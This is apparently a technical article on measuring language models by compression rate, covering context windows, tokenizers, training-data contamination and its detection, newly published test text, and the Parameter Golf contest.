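A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so evaluators have to divide up long texts. Cutting them into separate chunks takes the least computation. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the first token in each has no context and the average token has about 512 tokens of it. A sliding window overlaps the chunks instead. In Parameter Golf, many entrants moved the window forward 64 tokens at a time and scored only the new ones, so that each had at least 960 tokens of context. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte without any change to the model, but took 16 times as much computation. In Tan and colleagues'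 results, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 differ by about the same amount, 0.031 bits per byte.

Li and colleagues compared several settings on their Wikipedia text. Their sliding window held 2,000 tokens and moved forward 512 at a time. The table gives compression rates in percent.

| Setting | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 2,000 tokens | 7.539 | 7.642 | 7.768 |
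| Chunks of 4,000 tokens | 7.409 | 7.509 | 7.662 |
| Chunks of 8,000 tokens | not tested | 7.462 | 7.606 |
| Sliding window of 2,000 tokens | 7.283 | 7.385 | 7.555 |

The short sliding window gave better scores than even the longest chunks, probably because the model never had to predict a token without preceding context. Llama-2 did better than Mistral in every setting where both were tested. But comparing Llama-2's score from the first row with Mistral's from the second would make Mistral look better.

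The same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text, depending on the tokenizer. The Danish leaderboard uses chunks of 1,024 tokens, which favours tokenizers with longer tokens because more text fits into each chunk. This choice is deliberate, because the leaderboard's author treats the tokenizer as part of the system under test.

Maliyawala and Lisal show that the scoring protocol can change which of two models scores better. They trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes. One predicted single bytes and had 2,048 bytes of context. The other predicted tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000 and had 512 tokens of context, which covered about 900 bytes of code. When each model used its own full context, the byte model was ahead on code by 0.024 bits per byte. When both had the same preceding bytes, the token model was ahead, at 0.600 against 0.656. When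 the researchers scored fixed windows of 2,048 bytes, the token model's score worsened to 0.843 because those windows were far longer than its training context. The researchers prefer the matched comparison but concede that it isn't neutral, since it gives the byte model less than half the context it trained with.

In their main test, Tan and colleagues avoid splitting texts into chunks by shortening them. They cut each sample until it has at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, then give every model the same shortened sample, so a model with longer tokens gets no extra text. A tokenizer outside the eight could still split a sample into more than 3,584 tokens. The method also tests only fairly short stretches of text, and models that do well on those may do less well later in a document.

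To measure this, Tan and colleagues ran 54 models on up to 32,768 bytes of each scientific paper. They divided the bits needed to encode each token evenly among its bytes, to compare models at the same place in the text. Between the first and second kilobyte, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size memory forward, had a compression rate 0.067 percentage points better than Qwen3-8B-Base. In the second half of the 32 kilobytes, its rate was 0.367 points worse. Falcon-H1-7B, which combines recurrence with attention, went from slightly behind Qwen to slightly ahead. No single context length is correct for such a comparison, so the evaluator's choice of length partly determines which model ranks higher.

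The scoring protocol also needs a rule for the start of each document. If an evaluator joins documents end to end, a model may begin predicting a recipe with the end of a court report as its context. If each document starts afresh, the model predicts the first token from a start marker, and some programs leave that token out of the score. If the token would have added 12 bits, omitting them while still counting its bytes lowers the score of a 400-byte news item by 0.03 bits per byte, and that of a 12,000-byte paper by only 0.001. Maliyawala and Lisal found that their token model's score left out the first token, while their byte model's score included the first byte. Correcting this changed the gap between the models by at most 0.001.

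### Settings to report

Two scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same text and treated it in the same way. A published score should therefore state:

- **Text:** the exact collection and version, any normalisation, and where the evaluator shortened the documents.
- **Byte count:** whether the divisor is the UTF-8 size of the text the model actually had to predict.
- **Model and tokenizer:** the exact versions of both, including any reduction in the precision of the weights.
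- **Tokenisation:** whether the score counts only the default tokenisation or estimates the sum over all of them.
- **Context:** the maximum length in tokens, roughly how many bytes that covers, and the length used in training.
- **Windows:** whether chunks overlap, how far the window moves each time, and which tokens count towards the score.
- **Document boundaries:** whether context carries over from one document to the next, what marks the start, and whether the first token counts.
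- **Averaging:** whether each byte, document or category has equal weight. Tan and colleagues weight by bytes within a category and then give all 14 categories equal weight, so a different mix of categories would produce a different overall score from the same predictions.

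## What happens to the score when the test text was in the training data?

Training on a text lowers a model's log loss on that text, so its compression score improves even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. One copy in a large training run usually saves very little, but dozens of copies can save a large share of the bits. Leading models are sometimes only a few hundredths of a percentage point apart, so even a small saving can change their ranking. Evaluators cannot reliably detect such a saving from the losses alone.

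### What one copy saves

Measuring the effect of a single copy requires two models that differ only in whether they trained on the text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to this with OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose training data and data order are published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. They grouped documents into 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted, and compared the result with the institute's own model, which had trained on neither document in any pair.

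For 4,832 of the pairs, the researchers had searched the training data for earlier copies and inserted the chosen document only once. Loss fell by 0.0221 nats per token more on the inserted documents than on their partners. If a token averages four bytes, this difference is about 0.008 bits per byte, or 0.1 percentage points of compression rate.

The partners are essential to this measurement because training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting others. Its loss fell by 0.0421 nats per token even on papers that the researchers never inserted. Inserting a particular paper lowered the loss on that paper by only a further 0.0232 nats per token. Someone who compared the two models on the inserted papers alone would have attributed both gains to memorisation.

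### Repeats, model size and later training

In the same experiment, the saving grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. At that rate, 32 copies would save about 0.7 nats (roughly one bit) per token.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also varied model size and the amount of training text. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of small models and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on held-out ones. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. In a 350-million-parameter model, accuracy rose by 11 points with 4 copies, 25 with 12, 44 with 32 and 51 with 144.

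More training text had the opposite effect. In the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points after training on about 40 tokens per parameter but made no detectable difference after 300, which is closer to current practice. To see why, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions during one early stretch of training and then continued on fresh text. After a further 100 tokens per parameter, even 144 copies no longer affected accuracy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found substantial forgetting, but in its experiment 144 copies still had a significant effect after the same amount of further training. Forgetting seems to depend on fresh text, because when Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model never completely lost its advantage on the inserted questions.

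Part of the explanation is weight decay, which gradually shrinks the contribution of earlier updates. Of an update made at step $t_1$, the fraction that remains directly in the weights at step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step *i* and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues infer that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data.

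Loss can still show signs of contamination after accuracy has returned to normal, because it responds to smaller changes. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage significantly lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's loss, but it took 16 copies for the model to get better at reproducing such passages word for word. Contamination is therefore likely to affect a compression score at fewer copies than it affects a test of recitation.

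Timing matters too. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. Inserting it only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies throughout. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for evenly spread copies, so the evidence is not entirely consistent. Developers often save curated text for the end of pretraining. For OLMo 2, this included Wikipedia and academic papers, which are also common choices for compression tests. After Banaei and colleagues put both their models through the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the average saving remained.

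### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorisation as a saving in code length. They compare the trained model's probability for a text, $q(x)$, with that of a reference model, $r(x)$, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

$$\text{mem}(x) \approx \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{r(x)}\right)$$

If the reference model encodes a text in 200 bits and the trained model encodes it in 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of the text. If the trained model uses 220 bits, it has memorised none of the text, because it uses more bits than the reference model.

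To find the most a model can store, the researchers trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

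The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it is storing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, so the model cannot have memorised much of the average text. But a test set is far smaller. The 7,000 samples in *Uncheatable Eval* contain at most 25 million tokens. At about two bits per token, memorising them all would take 50 million bits, less than 0.2% of the model's capacity. The ordinary score would not count those bits, because it leaves out the model's size. Limited capacity therefore does not protect the score if the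 test text occurs often in training. However, Morris and colleagues trained on their random sequences hundreds of times or more, and a model memorises much less from a single copy.

### Overlap in older test sets

Researchers used to make a test set by setting aside a random part of a collection and training on the rest. This fails if the collection contains duplicates, because copies of the same text can end up in both parts. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four standard collections and found that 4.6% of the validation examples in C4 (web pages) had a near-duplicate in the training data, as did 14.4% in RealNews, 4.9% in LM1B (news sentences) and 0.7% in Wiki-40B (Wikipedia). One 61-word passage of wedding-decoration advice appeared 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in its validation data.

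Transformer-XL, an early language model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 (3.3 bits per token) on validation sentences with near-duplicates in the training data and 23.6 (4.6 bits per token) on the unique ones. On the official validation set, which contains both kinds, its code length in bits per token was about 2.5% lower than on the unique sentences alone.

Some of this difference may not come from memorisation, since repeated text is often formulaic and easy to predict. Lee and colleagues tested this by training new models on C4 with and without its duplicates. The models had similar perplexity on unique validation text, but those trained without duplicates did significantly worse on the duplicated examples. At least part of the advantage on those examples therefore came from training on copies.

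### How a small leak changes a ranking

Suppose a model has memorised a fraction *f* of the test text, which it compresses to a rate *m*, and compresses the rest at its normal rate *r*. Its score is then

$$r' = (1-f)\,r + f\,m$$

In the July 2026 results from Tan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 6.24%, Gemma-4-26B-A4B 6.26% and Mistral-Small-24B 6.28%. If Mistral had memorised 1% of the test bytes and compressed them to 0.6% (an assumed figure, about a tenth of the normal rate), its score would fall to 0.99 × 6.28 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 6.22%, moving it from last to first among the three. Memorising just over 0.7% would be enough. To match Gemma-4-31B, which leads the whole table at 6.00%, Mistral would have to memorise about 5%, close to the overlap that Lee and colleagues found in C4.

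This calculation assumes that the memorised text is spread evenly over the 14 categories, which count equally towards the overall score. If all of it were in one category, the effect would depend on how hard that category is to compress. Memorising 14% of the fiction would lower Mistral's score to 6.19, but memorising 14% of the C++ code would lower it only to 6.25, because the code already takes few bits.

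Light exposure to many test documents could have a similar effect. If Mistral had trained once on every test document, and this had lowered its score by the 0.1 points estimated from OLMo 2 1B, its score would be about 6.18. The actual reduction could be larger or smaller, because Mistral is much bigger and has a different training history.

### Detecting exposure from the loss

When a model does well on a text, the code length alone can't show whether the model predicts such text well or has trained on it:

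$$\text{measured code length} = \text{code length without exposure} - \text{saving from exposure}$$

An evaluator knows only the left-hand side. Most methods for detecting training text are attempts to estimate how long the code would have been without exposure. The simplest method flags any text with a low loss. The zlib method compares the loss with the text's size after compression by zlib, an ordinary compression program, to account for texts that are easy to compress anyway. Min-K% Prob uses only the least probable tokens, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few to which the model assigns very low probability.

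Huang and colleagues ran Min-K% Prob on the benchmark questions and then excluded the Qwen models from their mathematics results. They did not run it on the 330 million characters of text in their compression tests, relying instead on the text's recent date.

The check would have been hard to interpret on a compression test, because the loss is the score. A rule that excluded models with unusually low losses would tend to exclude the best compressors, whether or not they had trained on the text. On a benchmark, an evaluator can compare a suspicious loss with accuracy, which is measured separately.

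Recent tests suggest that these detection methods are weak. Researchers usually measure them by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text as more suspicious than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models, using seen and unseen texts with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.66 for Min-K% Prob and 0.65 for plain perplexity. The methods did best on curated mathematics problems. On ordinary pretraining text, Min-K% Prob scored only 0.57.

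Earlier results looked better, partly because researchers often used old documents as the seen texts and new ones as the unseen texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a classifier can score well on such a test without using the language model, because old and new texts differ in other ways. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, mismatches between the two groups shifted the AUC by up to 0.42.

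Test text is much easier to detect when it was repeated in the training data. The table gives the AUC of detection by plain loss for the 8-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
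| MMLU questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

These methods would therefore probably catch a test set that a developer had trained on dozens of times, but not one that appeared once in a web crawl. Morris and colleagues similarly predict from their capacity measurements that loss-based detection should fail on the average training text for any model trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter, as most current models are.

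An evaluator with a suitable comparison model can do better, but only for whole collections of documents. Banaei and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents. Even with the institute's otherwise identical model for comparison, their main method caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. With 13 matched pairs of documents, however, they had an 80% chance of detecting that training had included the collection. For the same chance, they needed 14 pairs with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the checkpoint from before the final training stage.

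A compression test usually has hundreds of documents, which is plenty, but the evaluator also needs similar documents that the model certainly did not train on and a closely related model that did not train on the test text. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to obtain both.

### Near-copies, quotations and boilerplate

Someone with access to the training data can search it for the test text, but exact matching misses a lot. Lee and colleagues used two methods. The first looked for identical runs of at least 50 tokens. In LM1B, it matched only 0.019% of the validation tokens, because most of the sentences are shorter than that. The second looked for documents with many short phrases in common, and flagged 4.9% of the sentences. It found an agency news story that two outlets had published with different opening words, and flight advertisements that differed only in cities, dates and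 numbers.

Shi and colleagues measured what share of each supposedly unseen text's 13-token sequences occurred anywhere in the training data, and rejected texts with an overlap of 20% or more. No arXiv papers passed, nor did any texts from a collection of mathematical code and proofs. Among the texts that did pass, the overlap still averaged 5.3%, and was highest for program code, at 9.3%. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that overlap checks can also miss contamination, since a lightly edited copy of a training text may no longer match the original.

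Text that appears in both the training data and the test is not always contamination. A new program may begin with a standard software licence, and a new article may quote a well-known speech, so predicting such passages is part of predicting new text. But these passages make a test less sensitive. Suppose two models compress the newly written parts of a set of programs to 5.0% and 5.5% of their original size, and a fifth of the bytes are licence text that both compress to almost nothing. Their scores would be about 4.0% and 4.4%, so the gap between them would shrink by a fifth.

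A republished news story or a copied function is more of a problem, because it helps only the models whose training data included the earlier version. Tan and colleagues use approximate matching to remove near-duplicates within their own test collection. They would need access to the models' training data to find near-copies there, and most developers keep that data private.

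## Does testing on newly published text solve the problem?

Testing on newly published text solves the most obvious part of the problem, because a model cannot have trained on a document first published after its release. But new documents can repeat old ones, and later models can train on the test set. The text also changes from month to month, so scores from different months are not directly comparable. People increasingly write with AI tools, which may make new text easier to predict for some models than for others.

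### Compression before and after the cutoff

Li and colleagues introduced the method on a large scale in 2024. Li and colleagues collected material for each of the 83 months from January 2017 to November 2023 and scored 14 base models on it. They saved a monthly version of 500 Wikipedia articles. Each month they also gathered about 1,270 stories from the BBC's front page, 530 arXiv papers and 400 code files from 75 GitHub projects, taking only files that were new or more than half rewritten. (They added images and audio too, but the models made these files larger instead of smaller.)

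The clearest result comes from comparing the LLaMA model family, whose training data ended around 2020, with Llama-2, whose data ended in September 2022. The two compressed BBC news about equally well up to January 2020. After that, LLaMA's compression worsened sharply, while Llama-2's stayed level until its own cutoff and then worsened as well. Both families were tested on the same news, so a change in the news cannot explain why they worsened at different times.

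For the other comparisons, the researchers treated 2017–2022 as the training period and 2023 as the test period. The table shows compression rates in percent for both periods. The earlier rate is calculated from the published 2023 rate and the change between the two periods.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | BBC news | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7.42 → 7.75 | 8.13 → 8.53 | 9.28 → 9.19 |
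| Mistral-7B | 7.53 → 7.64 | 7.43 → 7.83 | 8.46 → 8.37 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.57 → 4.67 | 7.24 → 7.99 | 8.39 → 8.38 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.37 → 4.00 | 6.66 → 7.37 | 8.30 → 8.24 |
| gzip | 37.78 → 37.66 | 36.49 → 37.29 | 33.07 → 33.00 |

The choice of test period can change how models rank. LLaMA-7B compressed the older Wikipedia text better than Mistral-7B by 0.11 percentage points, but compressed the 2023 text worse by the same amount. The largest models' compression worsened the most on the newer text. Based on the published rates, LLaMA-65B needed 31% more bits for the 2023 Wikipedia text than for the earlier versions, although the paper's discussion gives 20%.

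A model's rate can rise after its cutoff because the text wasn't in its training data, because that data doesn't cover recent events, or because the text itself is harder to compress. Gzip has no training data, so it gives a rough check on whether the text became harder. Its rate on news rose by about 2% in 2023, compared with 5% for LLaMA-7B, so harder text probably explains part of the models' worse results on news. On Wikipedia, gzip did slightly better in 2023, while 13 of the 14 models did worse.

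*Longitudinal Evaluation of LLMs via Data Compression*, the LLM-Compressive project's website, extends the data to 2024 and treats a steady curve as a sign of good generalisation and a rising one as a sign of overfitting. However, a rising curve does not necessarily show overfitting, because even a model that had memorised nothing would need extra bits for the name of a new prime minister. A steady curve may mean only that the model's training data ended later. Seven of the nine model families have no disclosed cutoff, and the models came out between February and November 2023, so some of them may have trained on part of the 2023 text.

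Another weakness of the Wikipedia test is that its 500 articles changed only gradually, so much of each "2023" version was older text that the models could have seen. Llama-2-13B compressed those versions to 6.66% of their original size, but compressed the English encyclopedia articles that Tan and colleagues collected in July 2026 only to 7.71%. Its lead over Llama-2-7B was 0.88 points on the first collection and 0.32 on the second. Differences in the articles and the amount of context may explain some of this, but one would also expect it if the larger model had memorised more of the old articles.

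### How Uncheatable Eval works

*Uncheatable Eval* collects new documents for every round instead of following the same ones over time. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* lists the sources as GitHub, arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, Wikipedia, the BBC and AO3, a fan-fiction archive. Tan and colleagues prepare the text as follows:

1. They collect documents published within a set period.
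2. They discard samples that are very short or contain abnormal sequences of characters.
3. They remove near-duplicates with a method called MinHash.
4. They standardise the characters, balance the languages in the non-English encyclopedia category, and shorten each sample so that it fits every model's context.
5. They score every model on the same 500 samples in each of 14 categories, and average the 14 compression rates.

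MinHash avoids comparing every document with every other in full. It breaks each document into a set of short overlapping phrases, turns each phrase into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number. For two documents with phrase sets *A* and *B*,

$$\Pr[\min h(A) = \min h(B)] = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A scrambling function turns each phrase into a number. If two documents have 100 different phrases between them and share 80, their smallest numbers have an 80% chance of matching. Repeating this with many scrambling functions estimates the overlap, and the program can then group documents whose numbers often match. This stops one widely copied press release from filling the news category.

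These were the six best of the 80 models in July 2026, with compression rates in percent:

| Model | Overall | English fiction | News | Non-English encyclopedia | Mathematics papers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.00 | 9.17 | 7.46 | 6.09 | 5.98 | 4.15 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.24 | 9.73 | 8.25 | 7.49 | 5.78 | 4.24 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 6.26 | 9.52 | 7.68 | 6.41 | 6.22 | 4.38 |
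| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.28 | 9.36 | 7.85 | 6.82 | 6.08 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.30 | 9.53 | 7.64 | 6.35 | 6.07 | 4.61 |
| RWKV7-G1J-13.3B | 6.31 | 9.30 | 8.01 | 6.87 | 6.13 | 4.42 |

Gemma-4-31B led in nine categories, including all five code categories. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B led in four of the five scientific categories and tied with Gemma in the fifth, biology. RWKV7-G1J came sixth, with just over half the parameters of the smallest model ranked above it.

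The overall ranking depends partly on the choice of categories. Removing the non-English encyclopedia category alone shrinks Gemma's lead over Qwen from 0.24 to 0.15 points. After adjusting for each model's general performance, Tan and colleagues found that models that were unusually good at scientific papers were usually also unusually good at code (a correlation of 0.84), and the same was true of news and fiction (0.81). Being unusually good at code was unrelated to being unusually good at news. Ten of the 14 categories are technical, so the average favours models with technical strengths.

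### Could a model have seen the text anyway?

The first release note for Uncheatable Eval, *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (2024), claimed that text from the past week or two was "impossible" to find in the training data of publicly released models. The project's leaderboard still described the test as "immune to data leaks" in November 2026. Tan and colleagues are more careful in the September 2026 paper, conceding that publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, that models may have seen copies of the text, and that the risk of contamination grows as a test set ages.

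If a model's training cutoff is undisclosed, an evaluator can instead test the model on text published after its release. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with FreshBench, which scores models on dated text from sources such as the BBC, Wikipedia and arXiv. A developer cannot add training text to weights that the public has already downloaded, so the approach works even if the developer discloses nothing about its data or gives a false cutoff.

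The rule has to hold for each model separately, and a leaderboard that adds new models to old test sets breaks it. The file history for Jellyfish042's *UncheatableEval* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows monthly test sets from May to October 2024 and quarterly ones from January to July 2025. It also shows that the January 2025 set was updated for Qwen3, which came out that April, and the April 2025 set for SmolLM3, which came out that July. In both cases, the text was public before the model's release. The project also publishes its test sets for download, which lets others check the scores but makes the text easy for developers to obtain.

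Following the rule means collecting new text and rescoring older models whenever an important model appears. This takes fairly little work for a compression test, since nobody has to write or mark new questions.

Newly published text may still cover old subjects. Zhu and colleagues sampled about 500 texts from Wikipedia and the BBC and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify their content. It labelled 97.8% of the Wikipedia texts as historical and 91.9% of the BBC texts as recent. One of the Wikipedia articles counted as new, from January 2017, was titled "History of India". These labels are consistent with the models' scores over time, which stayed roughly flat on Wikipedia but gradually worsened on BBC news.

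An article on a historical subject is more likely than a news report to borrow sentences from existing sources, though the subject alone does not make it contaminated. An evaluator who wants wording that no model has seen should therefore prefer news or new fiction to encyclopedia articles, and should not rely on the publication date alone.

### Scores from different months

Models generally do worse on text from further beyond their training period, a result that *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) traces to early work by Lazaridou and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues measured the trend by fitting a straight line to each model's bits per character over time:

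$$\text{BPC}_i = a\,i + b$$

Here *i* counts two-month steps, and a positive *a* means compression is getting worse. On Wikipedia, the correlation between model size and *a* was 0.50, so compression tended to worsen faster for larger models. That fits Li and colleagues' results, and the loss of memorised text could explain both.

A score can also change because the text changes. The table compares Gemma-4-31B's July 2026 results with those on the project's leaderboard in late November. The model's weights were the same both times.

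| Category | July results | November leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.00 | 6.29 |
| Markdown documents | 7.86 | 9.10 |
| Python | 4.15 | 4.73 |
| JavaScript | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| Computer science papers | 6.59 | 6.97 |
| News | 7.46 | 7.53 |
| English fiction | 9.17 | 9.13 |
| C++ | 3.16 | 3.08 |

Markdown became much harder to compress between July and November, while C++ and fiction became slightly easier. A change in the scoring settings could have contributed, but it would probably have moved all the categories in the same direction, which suggests that most of the difference comes from the text. Gemma's November score is worse than the July scores of the next three models, so anyone who combined the two lists could rank Gemma, the best model, fourth.

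Differences between models tested on the same collection are much more stable. Gemma led Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 0.24 points in July and by 0.23 in November. Models with close scores can still change order. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B was 0.02 points ahead of Qwen2.5-32B in July and 0.05 behind it in November. A long-running leaderboard should therefore report both each model's raw score and its difference from a fixed reference model on the same text.

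An old reference model can also help reveal leaks. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, so it cannot have trained on either 2026 collection. Its overall rate rose by 0.32 points between them. If the leaderboard's text is the later of the two, as seems likely, the rate of a model that had trained on the July text should have worsened by more than Llama's. Gemma-4-31B's rate rose by 0.29 points and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's by 0.28, so neither shows an obvious leak. The check could easily miss a small one, though, and as a proportion of its score, Gemma's rise was slightly larger than Llama's (4.8% compared with 4.2%).

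In the July results, other differences between models mattered more than any unfair advantage newer models could get from training on text about more recent events. Llama-2-13B compressed the 2026 news to 7.99%, better than Ministral-3-14B (8.22%) or Qwen3.5-9B (8.60%), although its training data ended almost four years earlier. The newer models compressed code and scientific papers far better than it did. Their developers may have given technical material a larger share of the training data, making the models somewhat worse at compressing ordinary prose.

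### Text written with AI

New text is also changing because of language models. Zhu and colleagues found that the bits per character models needed for arXiv papers fell sharply around March 2024. They noted that this coincided with a peak in visits to ChatGPT, and suggested that people had begun to write more like language models. If so, the scores improved because the papers became more predictable, without any improvement in the models.

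The timing alone is weak evidence. A change in how the researchers collected or cleaned the papers could cause a similar fall, and they did not separate papers written with AI from the rest. The trend has not been steady either. On the November leaderboard, Gemma-4-31B needed more bits than in July for all four categories of arXiv papers.

There is firmer evidence that the supply of papers is changing. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a statement for arXiv, Boboris (2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024, and attributes part of the increase to AI tools. According to Avasthi (2026), submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same period. Since October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, which may change the mix again. These figures don't show how much of the text AI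 wrote, but a random sample of computer science papers from 2026 will differ from a 2024 sample in subjects and probably in style.

AI-written text could also favour the model that wrote it, whose probabilities are the true ones for that text. If a fraction *s* of a test comes directly from model A, and model B needs *d* more bits per byte than A on that text, then A gains an advantage over the whole test of

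$$\text{advantage} = s \times d$$

Suppose model A wrote 20% of the text, and model B needs 0.05 more bits per byte than A to encode that part. A's advantage over the whole text is then 0.01 bits per byte, or about 0.13 percentage points of compression rate. That is roughly half of Gemma's lead over Qwen, and it would not show which model was more capable.

In practice, people generally use post-trained assistants, give them instructions that do not appear in the finished text, and edit the result. The base model behind an assistant may therefore have only a small advantage in compressing the assistant's text. Another company's base model could have a larger advantage if its training data contained many documents written by that assistant.

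Zhu and colleagues' results do not show whether some models benefited more than others. An evaluator could find out by asking several assistants to write articles from the same outlines, collecting human articles on the same subjects, and scoring each base model on each set of articles. If each model did unusually well on text from assistants in its own model family, the evaluator could estimate how much AI-written text it would take to change a ranking.

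Text written before such assistants were common would avoid this problem, but it would probably be in the models' training data. Evaluators can reduce the risk by choosing sources where they know who wrote the text and how. Software that claims to detect AI writing is less attractive, because a detector that relies on how predictable a text is would remove the most predictable documents, including human ones, and so change the quantity the test measures.

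### Private text

A developer can avoid many of these problems by testing on text that it has never published. OpenAI's researchers described doing this in a 2025 conversation about training GPT-4.5, which *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts, quotes at length. They said that the usual approach in the field is to measure how well a model compresses held-out data that people consider good. They called the company's internal codebase "a very good held out" set, because they knew it was not on the internet, and joked that a model is its "monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code.)

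Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says that loss on private data became the core metric, with less reliance on public benchmarks. The remarks it quotes support only the narrower claim that internal code was the best held-out set OpenAI's researchers had found. Even so, a leading developer with access to every public benchmark thought log loss on private text was worth relying on.

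The researchers also warned that a held-out set can be too similar to the training data. In that case, a change that only makes a model memorise better will appear to make it more capable. Private code can have this problem too, because companies copy open-source libraries and standard examples into their repositories. If the engineers also write code with the company's models, the repository gradually fills with text generated by models similar to the next one tested. A codebase is also a narrow sample of language, and researchers who choose among many training runs by their loss on it may gradually favour models that fit its peculiarities.

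Outsiders cannot confirm that the developer kept the code out of training, check the byte counts, or run a competitor's model on the same files. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set, a short string that changes if anyone alters the text. This would later prove that the test set had not changed, but not that the developer had kept it out of the training data.

An independent organisation could hold the private text instead. If a model's weights are public, the organisation can run the model on its own computers, so the developer never receives the text. Other people would still have to trust the organisation's scoring program, and small errors in counting bytes or handling context can reverse a ranking. The organisation could publish the text and code after each round so that anyone could check the scores, then use different text for the next round.

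## What happened when a thousand people competed on a compression score?

In Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in the spring of 2026, the best accepted score improved by about 14%, and participants also submitted many better-looking scores that were invalid. Most of the invalid scores came from faults in the programs that computed them, not from memorised text. However, a data-preparation error put most of the test text into some entries' training data. This seems to have improved their scores by no more than about 0.015 bits per byte, but that was enough to take the lead on the second-to-last day.

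### The contest and its result

An entry consisted of a training program and a compressed model, together no larger than 16 million bytes. Training could take up to ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, and evaluation could take up to another ten. The score was bits per byte on 50,000 documents (about 151 MB) from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Participants were supposed to train only on the rest of the collection. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. Participants submitted entries as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a public code repository, so anyone could read, copy or criticise them.

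The size limit ruled out the crudest form of cheating, storing the whole test text, which would take up 20 MB even at the winning compression rate. The rules on evaluation were looser. Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a page of contest documentation from March, encourages "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies". Participants could also modify the scoring program and submit it as part of their entry.

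OpenAI's baseline model scored 1.2244. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, the best score fell to about 1.12 in the first five days and to 1.064 a month later. Few single techniques improved the score by more than 1%. Participants stored weights in 6 bits instead of 8, which freed about 4 MB for a larger network. They also ran the same layers several times to get more computation from the same weights. Overlapping the evaluation windows improved the score without changing the model.

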